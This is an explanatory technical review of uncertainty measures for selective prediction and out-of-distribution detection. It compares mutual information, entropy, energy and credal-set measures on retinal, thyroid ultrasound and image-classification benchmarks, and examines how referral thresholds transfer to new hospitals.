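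Band and colleagues take dropout's advantage as a sign that accounting for lack of knowledge can improve reliability, but the evidence that disagreement among dropout's predictions caused the improvement is weak. Dropout reached 100% accuracy at a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points lower than the single network needed, but it also recognized far more of the severe cases before any referral. The deep ensemble's entropy also includes disagreement among its members, yet the ensemble did somewhat worse than the single network after referral.

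The researchers had expected a good model to recognize severe cases but be less certain about them. The model with dropout was usually more certain about them, and a random severe scan had higher entropy than a random milder one only 35% of the time. Referral still worked, probably because advanced disease is often easier to see.

### How pooling hides the failure

A deployed system usually receives familiar and unfamiliar scans together, so the researchers also pooled the test sets. The next table gives accuracy for the country shift, averaged over all referral rates.

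| Method | US scans | Indian scans | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.9% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| Dropout | 96.8% | 88.9% | 95.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 96.5% | 91.0% | 95.9% |
| Dropout ensemble | 97.3% | 89.0% | 96.4% |

Indian scans make up only 6.4% of the pool, so the pooled figures are within a percentage point of the US ones. The dropout ensemble has the best pooled result of all twelve methods, although entropy referral barely helped it on Indian scans. The problem is also hard to see in its pooled results without referral, an accuracy of 91.4% and an AUC of 0.929. When the researchers gave the two countries equal weight, its average accuracy over all referral rates fell to 92.0%, and an ensemble based on another variational method had the highest average, 94.1%.

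Pooling can make a shift look like an improvement. Adding the severe scans to the milder ones raised the single network's AUC from 0.820 to 0.863, although the network missed a quarter of the severe cases. AUC measures how often a diseased scan scores higher than a healthy one, and the severe scans were easier to rank above the healthy ones than the moderate scans were. Many severe scans still scored below the threshold for calling a scan diseased. Pooled accuracy was also much higher, at 86.8%, than the 74.4% accuracy on severe scans. Anyone testing a classifier for a new site should report the new data separately.

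### Splitting mutual information by disease grade

Confusing no disease with mild disease does little harm, but calling a severe case healthy can cost a patient their sight. Mutual information gives one number for both kinds of confusion. Toure and Stephens split it into a contribution from each class k:

C_k = Var[p_k] / (2μ_k)

Here μ_k is the average probability that the members assign to class k, and Var[p_k] is the variance of those probabilities. The contributions add up to approximately the mutual information.

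The formula comes from replacing each member's entropy with a quadratic approximation around the average prediction. The linear terms cancel when averaged over the members. The second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, and no term mixes two classes, so the members' average entropy is approximately the entropy of the average prediction minus the sum of Var[p_k]/(2μ_k) over the classes. Mutual information is the difference between these two entropies, so it is approximately that sum.

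Suppose two members assess two scans, with three possible answers:

| | Healthy | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A, member 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scan A, member 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scan A, contribution C_k | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Scan B, member 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scan B, member 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Scan B, contribution C_k | 0.007 | 0 | 0.025 |

For the class in dispute, the variance is 0.01 and the average probability is 0.2, so C_k is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. Both scans have the same prediction, the same entropy and the same mutual information of 0.033 nats, which is close to the 0.032 that the class contributions add up to. A selector that uses only the contribution from severe disease would withhold the prediction for scan B first.

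With plain variance, disagreement about rare classes disappears. Dividing by μ_k prevents this, but it also makes the approximation unreliable for those classes. If one member in a hundred gives a class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, C_k is 0.495, but the class's exact share of the mutual information is only 0.046. Toure and Stephens flag such cases with a check based on skewness.

They tested the method on 7,948 retinal scans, using a Bayesian network and 30 random draws of its weights per scan. They merged the two most advanced grades into one, called severe here. The table shows averages for the severe scans:

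| Network's answer for a severe scan | Scans | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 107 | 0.024 |
| Moderate disease | 220 | 0.027 |
| Severe disease (correct) | 128 | 0.026 |

Severe cases that the network called healthy had slightly lower mutual information, on average, than those it called moderate, although patients called moderate would still receive treatment. The contributions of individual classes differed more. The moderate class contributed half of the mutual information (0.012) when the network called a severe case healthy, while the healthy class contributed the most (0.013) when it called the case moderate. These are averages over many scans, so they don't show that the breakdown by class can identify the type of error on a single scan.

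### What the split did for referral

For selective prediction, Toure and Stephens used the larger of the contributions from moderate and severe disease, which this report calls the critical-class score. They counted a critical miss when the classifier gave a patient with moderate or severe disease a grade that needs no treatment. Their main measure is the share of accepted critical cases that the classifier missed, averaged over all levels of coverage.

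They also tried a boundary score, which is high when the members shift probability between a grade that needs treatment and one that doesn't. For each such pair of grades, it multiplies the geometric mean of their contributions by the strength of the negative correlation between their probabilities. Lower values in the table are better.

| Signal | Bayesian network | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
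| Predictive entropy | 0.604 | 0.249 | – |
| Mutual information | 0.436 | 0.425 | 0.354 |
| Critical-class score | 0.285 | 0.419 | 0.390 |
| Boundary score | 0.416 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

With the Bayesian network, the critical-class score improved on mutual information by 35%. With dropout, the two were almost equal, and with the ensemble, mutual information was better. Entropy was much worse than mutual information with the Bayesian network but much better with dropout. The choice between the Bayesian network, dropout and the ensemble therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of uncertainty score. The researchers attribute the critical-class score's poor result with dropout to skewed probabilities. Skewness doesn't explain the score's result with the ensemble, because the approximation passed their check there on 85% of severe scans.

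The Bayesian network's gain is also smaller when measured by the number of missed patients rather than the miss rate. At 80% coverage, the classifier missed 30.2% of the accepted critical cases with the critical-class score, 33.9% with mutual information and 40.1% with entropy. But entropy sent many more critical cases to an expert, so fewer were left among the accepted cases. The classifier missed about 390, 401 and 413 patients respectively, compared with 655 without referral. Entropy also gave the highest overall accuracy of the three at that coverage, 84.2% against 82.7% for the critical-class score.

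A simpler method did just as well for the Bayesian network, scoring 0.284. It adds up the probabilities of the grades that need treatment and computes ordinary mutual information for the resulting two groups. Toure and Stephens left it out of their main comparison partly because the calculation failed when a probability was close to 0 or 1. That failure looks fixable, since 0 ln 0 is conventionally taken as 0.

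These referral results all come from test scans drawn from the same three collections as the training data, including EyePACS and APTOS. The networks had been trained on Indian scans, so it remains untested whether either new score would have flagged the confident errors that entropy missed in the country shift.

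## Thyroid ultrasound: a disagreement threshold moved to a new dataset

In the retinal benchmark, the researchers chose the share of scans to refer separately for each test set. A clinic that installs someone else's classifier usually starts with the developer's threshold instead. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such a threshold transfers. The paper's system estimates from an ultrasound image whether a thyroid nodule, a lump in a gland in the neck, is malignant, and suggests whether the patient needs a needle biopsy. Its main signal for withholding a prediction is mutual information.

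### The ensemble and its two-stage rule

The researchers developed the system on TN5000, a collection of 5,000 images, about 71% of which show malignant nodules. The images came from the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, according to *Malignancy-Aware Dual-Task Heatmap Decoupling for thyroid ultrasound nodule detection and classification*. Sadib and colleagues divided the collection into five groups of 1,000 and tested on each in turn. Each time, they used 3,000 of the other 4,000 images for training, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 for calibration and 400 to set the thresholds.

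Each ensemble has five networks that start from the same weights, pretrained on ImageNet, and differ only in the random seed used for training. They may therefore disagree less than networks trained from scratch.

The researchers calibrated each network separately with vector scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that multiplies each raw output by its own constant and adds another. They then averaged the five malignancy probabilities and computed the mutual information. The rule has two stages:

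1. If the mutual information is above a threshold, the image goes to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise, the system suggests no biopsy if the average malignancy probability is below a lower threshold, and recommends a biopsy if it reaches an upper one. Images in between also go to a radiologist.

The mutual information threshold is a quantile, set in the main analysis so that 80% of the 400 threshold images fall at or below it and pass the gate. The researchers then chose the two probability thresholds so that, among the images that passed, at least 98% of no-biopsy suggestions were for benign nodules and at least 95% of biopsy recommendations were for malignant ones.

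The mutual information thresholds were between 0.0065 and 0.0111 nats, which correspond to little disagreement among the members. Toure and Stephens approximate mutual information with two classes as the variance of the members' probabilities divided by 2p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average probability. At an average of 0.9, a threshold of 0.010 corresponds to a standard deviation of about four percentage points.

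### Results on the development images

On the TN5000 test images, the ensemble had an AUC of 0.9377 for distinguishing malignant from benign nodules. Calibration lowered its expected calibration error from 0.0288 to 0.0138. The table shows where the two-stage rule sent the images; the benign row was calculated from the published totals.

| | No biopsy suggested | Biopsy recommended | Sent to radiologist | Total |
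|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 14 | 2,852 | 708 | 3,574 |
| Benign | 429 | 148 | 849 | 1,426 |
| Total | 443 | 3,000 | 1,557 | 5,000 |

The rule referred 31.14% of the images and suggested no biopsy for 14 of the 3,574 malignant ones. If we count those 14 and the 148 biopsies recommended for benign nodules as errors, 4.7% of the system's 3,443 suggestions were wrong. The rule referred 60% of the benign images but only 20% of the malignant ones, so its referral rate depends heavily on the proportion of benign images.

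The rule was unstable even before any shift. Across the five groups, the lower probability threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.378 and the upper one from 0.55 to 0.92, partly because some sets of 400 images contained few with a low malignancy probability. The referral rate ranged from 22.9% to 39.3%. The collection has no patient identifiers, so images of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets, which would make these results look better than they are.

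### Mutual information ranked the errors worst

Sadib and colleagues compared mutual information with the maximum averaged probability and with predictive variance, the variance of the five malignancy probabilities. The second column gives the usual area under the risk-coverage curve, and the third gives the replacement that Traub and colleagues recommend. Lower values are better, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

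| Signal | Area under the risk-coverage curve | Average share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.0450 (0.0395–0.0512) | 0.0304 (0.0273–0.0337) |
| Predictive variance | 0.0361 (0.0318–0.0408) | 0.0262 (0.0234–0.0291) |
| Maximum probability | 0.0309 (0.0273–0.0349) | 0.0229 (0.0207–0.0254) |

Paired comparisons confirmed that mutual information was worse than variance and maximum probability on both measures. Given the ensemble's error rate of 11.2%, the third column implies an AUROC for detecting errors of about 0.76 for mutual information, 0.80 for variance and 0.83 for maximum probability.

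The task has two classes, so predictive entropy would rank the images exactly as maximum probability does. The result therefore clearly favors entropy over mutual information on unshifted data. Even a single network's maximum probability ranked that network's errors better (0.0324 on average) than mutual information ranked those of the five-network ensemble.

The difference was smaller when the researchers ran the full two-stage rule with each signal. The rule referred 31.1% of images with mutual information, 30.0% with variance and 32.3% with maximum probability. In the same order, the share of malignant images with a no-biopsy suggestion was 0.39%, 0.22% and 0.14%, or about 14, 8 and 5 images, and the confidence intervals overlap. The second stage probably makes up for much of mutual information's weakness. If all five networks give a nodule a 50% chance of being malignant, the image passes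 the disagreement gate, but the second stage usually sends it to a radiologist because its probability is in the middle range.

Sadib and colleagues state that mutual information wasn't the best signal, but they kept it as the main one because their hypothesis was about disagreement.

### The frozen system on 614 new images

The external images are the test portion of TN3K, which *Mamba- and ResNet-Based Dual-Branch Network for Ultrasound Thyroid Nodule Segmentation* describes as a collection from Zhujiang Hospital of Southern Medical University. Only 38% of the 614 images show malignant nodules. Sadib and colleagues trained a final ensemble on TN5000 and applied it to these images without changing its calibration or thresholds. The AUC fell to 0.7870, and the calibration error rose to 0.1899, almost fourteen times its earlier value.

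The system referred 83.7% of the new images, using a gate that only half of the development images would pass. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 31.14% on TN5000, which came from the looser 80% gate. With the 80% gate, referral rose from 31.14% on TN5000 to 63.0% on the new images. The table gives results for all five frozen gates.

| Development images passing the gate | No biopsy suggested | Biopsy recommended | Sent to radiologist | Wrong suggestions |
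|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 94 | 514 (83.7%) | 22 of 100 |
| 70% | 6 | 178 | 430 (70.0%) | 62 of 184 (34%) |
| 80% | 6 | 221 | 387 (63.0%) | 83 of 227 (37%) |
| 90% | 6 | 152 | 456 (74.3%) | 35 of 158 (22%) |
| 95% | 6 | 154 | 454 (73.9%) | 35 of 160 (22%) |

With the 80% gate, the system referred twice the share of images it had before, but the error rate among its remaining suggestions rose from 4.7% to 37%. All the wrong suggestions were biopsies for benign nodules. The system cleared no malignant nodules, but it cleared only six nodules in total, so its true error rate when clearing nodules could still be almost 40%.

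Loosening the gate from 80% to 90% increased referrals instead of reducing them, because the researchers chose a new pair of probability thresholds for each gate. A looser gate lets through more doubtful development images, so the upper threshold had to rise to keep 95% of the biopsy recommendations correct. On TN3K, at least 69 images that had received a suggestion under the 80% gate fell between the two thresholds under the 90% gate. At least one probability threshold therefore transferred badly, as did the disagreement threshold.

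The class mix accounts for part of the change. If the system had treated malignant and benign images as it did on TN5000, the larger share of benign images would have raised referral from 31% to about 44% and the error rate among suggestions from 4.7% to about 12%. The rest must come from other differences. For example, the researchers cut out the nodules using rectangular boxes in TN5000 but along traced outlines in TN3K, and they couldn't separate the effect of this change from differences between the hospitals.

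They report these outcomes for the mutual information gate, so it's unclear whether a threshold on maximum probability would have transferred better.

### How a quantile becomes a different referral rate

Suppose ten development images have mutual information scores of 1, 2, 3, ..., 10 thousandths of a nat. A developer who wants to refer 20% of images to a radiologist sets the threshold at 8, so the images with scores of 9 and 10 are referred. At a new hospital, every score doubles, giving 2, 4, 6, ..., 20. Six of the ten images are now above 8, so the referral rate is 60%. The order of the images hasn't changed, and a threshold of 16 would bring the rate back to 20%.

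The new referral rate is the share of new scores above the old quantile, so it can be anything from 0 to 100%. Mutual information is especially easy to push over a threshold because it grows roughly with the square of the spread between members, so a 41% wider spread about doubles it.

Setting thresholds this way is common. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) sets its threshold at a quantile of the entropies of correctly classified training images and limits rejection to 25% by default. That limit applies only to the images used to choose the threshold, so the rejection rate at a new hospital could exceed 25%.

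A threshold kept unchanged on a new dataset can also allow too many errors. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) set thresholds for outlining twelve organs so that the system would miss at most 10% of each. On a second dataset, the average share missed exceeded 10% for seven organs. For the duodenum, it rose from 6% to 30%.

### Resetting the threshold without labels

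An operator can recompute a quantile using only the new images' scores. *Seeing the Options* (2026) tested this on agents that navigate websites visually and abstain when none of the available options is right. Computing a separate quantile for each trained version from unlabelled requests reduced the variation in abstention by 61–65% compared with one fixed threshold.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* gives an example from clinical use. The system recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, more than the researchers had planned. After about two weeks, they adjusted the thresholds using the incoming data, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study, so the system still ranked cases as well as before and only the thresholds needed adjusting.

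Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, found the same pattern in children's chest X-rays. Their pretrained classifiers separated pneumonia from normal scans well on the test images, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.97. But at thresholds set on validation images, the classifiers mislabeled about 40% of the normal scans as pneumonia. The researchers then moved each threshold so that the share of scans classified as pneumonia matched an assumed prevalence. Average balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 0.787 to 0.863, close to the 0.870 possible with thresholds chosen using the test labels. The method needs no labels, but it requires an estimate of the prevalence, and a wrong estimate would misplace the threshold.

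None of this restores the error rate if the classifier itself has become less accurate. In the earlier example, the classifier's errors rise from 100 to 300 in 1,000 images, and its old threshold withholds 333 predictions instead of 200, for a selective risk of 9%. If the operator resets the threshold to withhold 200 again, even a perfect ranking leaves 100 errors among 800 predictions, a selective risk of 12.5%. Resetting the threshold therefore removes some useful referrals.

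An operator of the thyroid system could have loosened its rule until only 31% of the TN3K images went to a radiologist. The system would then have made suggestions for about 420 images instead of 227, even though 37% of the 227 suggestions were already wrong.

Matching the whole distribution of scores, which worked for mammography scanners, has a similar problem when the class mix changes. Only 38% of the TN3K images show a malignant nodule. If matching had made the system recommend a biopsy for 60% of the images, the same share as on TN5000, at most 64% of those recommendations could have been for malignant nodules. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes how the same matching can instead be used to detect a change in prevalence.

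Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a general limit on methods that have no labels. They study classifiers that return a set of plausible classes, which should contain the correct class for a fixed share of the images in each class. With two classes, returning both is much like referring the image. The proof constructs two possible hospitals whose unlabelled images have the same distribution, but images in a certain region belong to class A at only one of them. The hospitals need different thresholds, but a method without labels receives the same data from both. However many unlabelled images it has, it must either fail at one hospital or return unnecessarily large sets at the other.

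The limit applies when the relation between images and labels can change in any way. If only the class mix changes, for instance, the scores within each class stay the same, so the old thresholds for each class remain valid.

Tests on image classifiers show that a good average can hide failure on a single class. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) examines models that match images to class names without training on the task. One method used unlabelled new images to adjust the sets of classes the model predicts for each image. The adjusted sets contained the correct class for 90% of images overall but for none of the images in the worst class. Recalibrating with labels from the new data raised coverage of the worst class to 75% but increased the average set size from 28 classes to 39.

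### What labels can and cannot repair

Labels let an operator measure the error rate and choose a threshold that meets a target, if one exists, but they don't improve the ranking. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network on each of three collections of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. The average AUC fell from 0.913 to 0.702. They labelled 10% of each new collection, between 48 and 70 images, and chose a new threshold for separating glaucoma from healthy eyes. Specificity rose from 0.506 to 0.670, but sensitivity fell to 0.609, so balanced accuracy improved only from 0.616 to 0.639.

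In the chest X-ray study, by contrast, the ranking had held up, and a threshold set without any labels recovered almost all of what had been lost. The thyroid ensemble's AUC of 0.787 on TN3K lies between the two, so a new threshold would probably help somewhat but wouldn't restore the TN5000 results. Rahman and colleagues gained more by changing the images. Adjusting every photograph's colours to a common reference raised the AUC on new collections from 0.702 to 0.755, and stronger random colour changes during training raised it to 0.754. On a fourth collection, every network performed close to chance, so no threshold could help.

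To give a threshold that includes the correct class for 95% of the images in each of two classes, with 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 86 labelled images per class. The total for both classes would be 172 of the 614 images in TN3K, more than twice the 48 to 70 images used to set each of the new glaucoma thresholds above. Beyond that minimum, halving the permitted error in the threshold takes about four times as many labels.

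Recalibrating the probabilities normally requires labels too. Temperature scaling fitted on old data reduced the calibration error of Vangala and colleagues' classifiers only from 0.172 to 0.169, and made it worse in 9 of 26 runs. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark covering four countries, calls recalibration on local images "not optional" when a model is used outside its training population.

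Developers can still prepare for a shift without labels from the new site. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners and stains. Adding a few unrelated images, such as pictures of textures, to the calibration set worked best for single networks. Calibrating each member before averaging, without the unrelated images, worked best for ensembles. Both steps tended to worsen calibration on unshifted data. Sadib and colleagues calibrated each member before averaging, but their calibration error still reached 0.19 on TN3K.

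### The cost of referring too many images

A clinic that planned for 31 referrals per 100 images would have received 63 from the thyroid system with the 80% gate, and 84 with the stricter gate. Radiologists would otherwise have read all 100, so the referrals do no harm by themselves. But the clinic has to run five networks and mark the location of each nodule, and this saves very little reading. The system cleared 30% of the benign nodules without a radiologist on TN5000, but only 6 of 378 (1.6%) on TN3K.

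Under Chow's rule, the remaining suggestions are worth using only if their errors cost less on average, per suggestion, than a radiologist's reading, assuming that the radiologist is always right. With a 37% error rate, an error must therefore cost less than 1/0.37, or about 2.7, readings. On TN5000, the limit was about 21 readings. An unnecessary biopsy almost certainly costs more than 2.7 readings, so with the 80% gate on TN3K, referring every case would have been cheaper. The stricter gate raises the limit only to about 4.5 readings.

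*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) describes an environmental monitoring system that referred every case for review, because its gate compared new measurements with the training data and marked every day at every new station as unfamiliar. The classifier's error rates at those stations were between 34% and 83%, and at eight of them full review had the lowest cost of the policies tested. A version of Chow's rule referred only 8–36% of the cases and never had the lowest cost. The study treats full review as a temporary fallback, to be followed by local calibration before sustained use.

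## Objects outside the training classes: why disagreement did worse than entropy

Every thyroid nodule at the new hospital was still either benign or malignant, so the system could in principle classify it correctly. A classifier trained on dogs and cars has no correct answer for a photograph of a mushroom, so the best coverage on such images is zero.

A test set containing only unseen classes has no correct predictions to compare the errors with. Researchers therefore test how well the uncertainty signal separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This task differs from detecting the classifier's errors, and Paplhám and colleagues found that uncertainty methods rank very differently on it than they do on regret.

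Mutual information looks well suited to detecting objects outside the training classes. It measures disagreement between networks, which should grow as inputs become less familiar, because networks trained on the same images can still differ on inputs unlike them. Unlike entropy, mutual information should also stay low on familiar but ambiguous photographs, and so raise fewer false alarms.

### Five networks and nine sets of unfamiliar images

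Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that people usually demonstrate this intuition on toy data with few dimensions. They tested it on photographs, using an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks trained on 200 ImageNet classes. On test images from those classes, the individual networks had an average error rate of 19.0%, compared with 16.3% for the ensemble.

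The nine unfamiliar sets ranged from easy to hard. One contained ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 training classes without overlapping them. Others contained everyday objects, wildlife from iNaturalist, textures, microscope images of colorectal cancer, frames from colonoscopy videos, and random noise. The last, ImageNet-O, contained images chosen because a trained network was confident about them.

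The main measure was the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. Some papers set the threshold to flag 95% of the unfamiliar images, and others set it to accept 95% of the familiar ones. With the second threshold, a rate of 58% means the classifier answers for 58 of every 100 unfamiliar images. A developer can set this threshold in advance because it requires only familiar images.

The table gives averages over the nine sets. The energy score is computed from a network's raw outputs and is explained below.

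| Signal | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One network, maximum probability | 0.845 | 66.55% |
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.12% |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.71% |
| Ensemble, maximum probability | 0.867 | 63.53% |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.882 | 57.97% |
| Ensemble, average entropy | 0.881 | 57.48% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.835 | 78.84% |
| Ensemble, averaged energy | 0.902 | 43.38% |

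Mutual information, which needs all five networks, did worse than the entropy of a single one. On iNaturalist its false positive rate was 90.05%, against 59.22% for one network's entropy. On average, its AUROC was only 2.5 points lower, but its false positive rate was almost 17 points higher. Mutual information therefore ranked many pairs of images correctly but was a poor choice for a selector that has to get 95% of one group right.

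Average entropy did about as well as predictive entropy, even though it ignores disagreement. On iNaturalist it did clearly better, with a false positive rate of 52.31% against 57.19%. Predictive entropy is average entropy plus mutual information, which measures disagreement, so adding disagreement made detection worse on those images. It helped on the textures, where predictive entropy did better than average entropy.

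### Why unsure members rarely disagree strongly

Suppose two members classify two photographs, with four possible classes. The first shows an unfamiliar flower, and the members give the classes probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The second shows a dog of a familiar but easily confused breed, and the members give (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). The scores, in nats, are:

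| Photograph | Average entropy | Mutual information | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar flower | 1.280 | 0.106 | 1.386 |
| Familiar dog | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

Both entropies flag the flower first, but mutual information flags the dog first, because it is high only when the ensemble members confidently predict different classes. For the flower, the members' top classes differ, but each member spreads its probability so widely that their predictions still overlap heavily.

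Xia and Bouganis found this pattern in their networks and say that mutual information fails because average entropy works. The individual networks' predictions were much less certain for unfamiliar images, which made average entropy a good signal and kept mutual information low.

With two classes, high average entropy leaves little room for mutual information. Predictive entropy cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so an average entropy of 0.6 leaves at most 0.093 for mutual information. With 200 classes, predictive entropy can reach 5.298 nats. Five members can produce at most 1.609 nats of mutual information, so average entropy restricts mutual information only when it is above 3.689. For example, five networks could each spread their probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes. Each would be very unsure, but together they would disagree as much as five networks can. The networks in the experiment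 evidently didn't behave like this. One plausible reason is that networks trained on the same photographs tend to consider the same few classes when they are unsure.

Even small values of mutual information could have been useful if they had been larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones with the same average entropy. Xia and Bouganis compared the two groups at each level of average entropy and found about the same mutual information in both, except on the textures, where it was slightly higher for the unfamiliar images. Mutual information also varied much less than average entropy, so average entropy largely determined how predictive entropy ranked the images.

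### The exception: images that make a network confident

Mutual information was the best signal on ImageNet-O. Images were included in the set only if a trained network was confident about them, which removes the usual sign of unfamiliarity. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each of their own networks was also more confident about these images, which made strong disagreement between them possible.

They cite a similar result in machine translation. Translation models sometimes copy an unfamiliar sentence with high confidence instead of translating it, and measures of disagreement detected those cases.

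The ImageNet-A test by Schweighofer and colleagues fits this explanation too. Its photographs also fool standard networks, and mutual information did very slightly better than entropy there when the ensemble consisted of whole networks. Disagreement may therefore help most with inputs on which individual networks are confidently wrong in different ways.

ImageNet-O remained difficult even so. Predictive entropy had a false positive rate of 77.45% on it, compared with 31.60% on the colonoscopy frames.

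### Why ensembles still helped, and the energy score

If disagreement is a poor signal, something else must explain why the ensemble does better than a single network. Xia and Bouganis propose treating each network as a detector that classifies images as familiar or unfamiliar. The five detectors make different mistakes, and averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes, just as averaging class probabilities improves ordinary predictions.

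They support this with a short derivation. Let U_m(x) be member m's uncertainty score, rescaled so that it can serve as a probability that the image is unfamiliar. Let s be the image's true group, and let P_m(s) be the probability that member m's detector gives to that group. Because the negative logarithm is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

−ln[(1/M) Σ_m P_m(s)] ≤ −(1/M) Σ_m ln P_m(s).

The averaged detector's log loss is therefore never higher than the members' mean log loss. The ensemble still benefits from differences among its members, but it does so by averaging over them instead of using the size of those differences as a signal. The inequality doesn't guarantee a lower false positive rate or that the ensemble will beat its best member. On random noise, the ensemble's predictive entropy had a false positive rate of 65.79%, slightly higher than the 64.78% for the average single network's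 entropy.

The explanation implies that averaging should also improve better detection scores than entropy. Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score, which uses the network's raw outputs v_k before softmax turns them into probabilities:

U(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(v_k)

Large raw outputs give a low energy, which indicates a familiar image. Softmax discards the overall level of the raw outputs, because adding the same amount to each one leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two classes, raw outputs of (10, 8) and (3, 1) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and an entropy of 0.365 nats, but their energies are −10.1 and −3.1. If unfamiliar objects produce weak outputs for every class, energy can detect them even when their entropy is low.

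Energy averaged over the five networks had the lowest mean false positive rate in the comparison, at 43.38%. Even a single network's energy did better than the ensemble's entropy, with a fifth of the computation. Energy didn't have this advantage on classes that closely resembled the training classes, where the ensemble's averaged energy had an AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.797 for predictive entropy, and both had false positive rates of about 80%.

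All these scores come from a classifier trained only on familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such scores measure whether a prediction has low confidence or an image has atypical features, not whether the image comes from another distribution.

### Other ways to measure disagreement

Mutual information is only one way to summarize how far the members differ, so its poor results might come from the formula. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with five alternatives in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. They computed all six measures from the same members' predictions, so differences in accuracy between models couldn't affect the comparison.

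Two alternatives treat the members as a sample of predictions, as mutual information does. Label-wise variance adds up the variances of the members' probabilities for each class. The Wasserstein distance looks for the single prediction p* that lies closest to all the members and adds up their distances from it:

W = ½ min over p* of Σ_m Σ_k |p_m(k) − p*(k)|

With two classes, W is the sum of the distances of the members' probabilities from their median. For the mild split in the earlier table of four inputs, where two members gave class A a probability of 0.7 and two gave it 0.3, W is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 when the probabilities move to 0.9 and 0.5, so it doesn't have the dependence on position that Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information.

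The other three measures use a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. Wang and colleagues recorded the lowest and highest probability that any member gave to each class, and included every distribution that stays within those ranges. They measured the size of the set in three ways:

- The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest.
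- Maximum mean imprecision considers every group of classes, such as "cat or dog", and takes the largest gap between the highest and lowest probability that the set allows for a group.
- The generalized Hartley measure is Σ_Q m(Q) log₂|Q|, where Q is a group of classes, |Q| is its size, and m(Q) is the weight that the set's lower probabilities assign to the group as a whole and not to any smaller group within it.

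With two classes, the Hartley measure and maximum mean imprecision both equal the width of the range, which is 0.4 for the mild split. With more classes, the computation needed for the Hartley measure grows quickly because it includes every group of classes. Ten classes have 1,024 groups, and the 200 classes in the 2022 experiment would have about 10⁶⁰. Credal measures also depend on the ensemble's most extreme members. Adding a member can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so a developer who enlarges the ensemble has to choose the threshold again.

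### The 2026 results

Wang and colleagues used six kinds of model: deep ensembles of five networks, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. They trained each ten times for every setting and used 14 benchmarks in total. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images in the four main tests. The ship classifiers learned six types of vessel from the SeaShip collection. The CIFAR-10 classifiers had to flag house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothing (FMNIST) as unfamiliar.

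| Measure | Ships from other collections | Corrupted ship images | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.869 | 0.825 | 0.766 | 0.864 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.866 | 0.830 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.882 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.873 |
| Generalized Hartley | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| Entropy difference | 0.852 | 0.793 | 0.780 | 0.874 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | 0.877 | 0.846 | 0.804 | 0.863 |

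The Hartley measure had the highest average in all four tests. On house numbers and corrupted ships, it beat each of the other five measures by a statistically significant margin with all six kinds of model. The Wasserstein distance was better than mutual information in every column and doesn't require going through all the groups of classes. Only the house numbers and clothing are clearly outside the training classes, since the corrupted ships still belong to the six familiar types.

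None of the six measures is predictive entropy, so the study can't show whether a better measure of disagreement would have beaten entropy. In the example of the flower and the dog, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4 for the flower and 0.8 for the dog, so it still ranks the familiar photograph as more uncertain, though by a factor of 2 instead of about 3.5.

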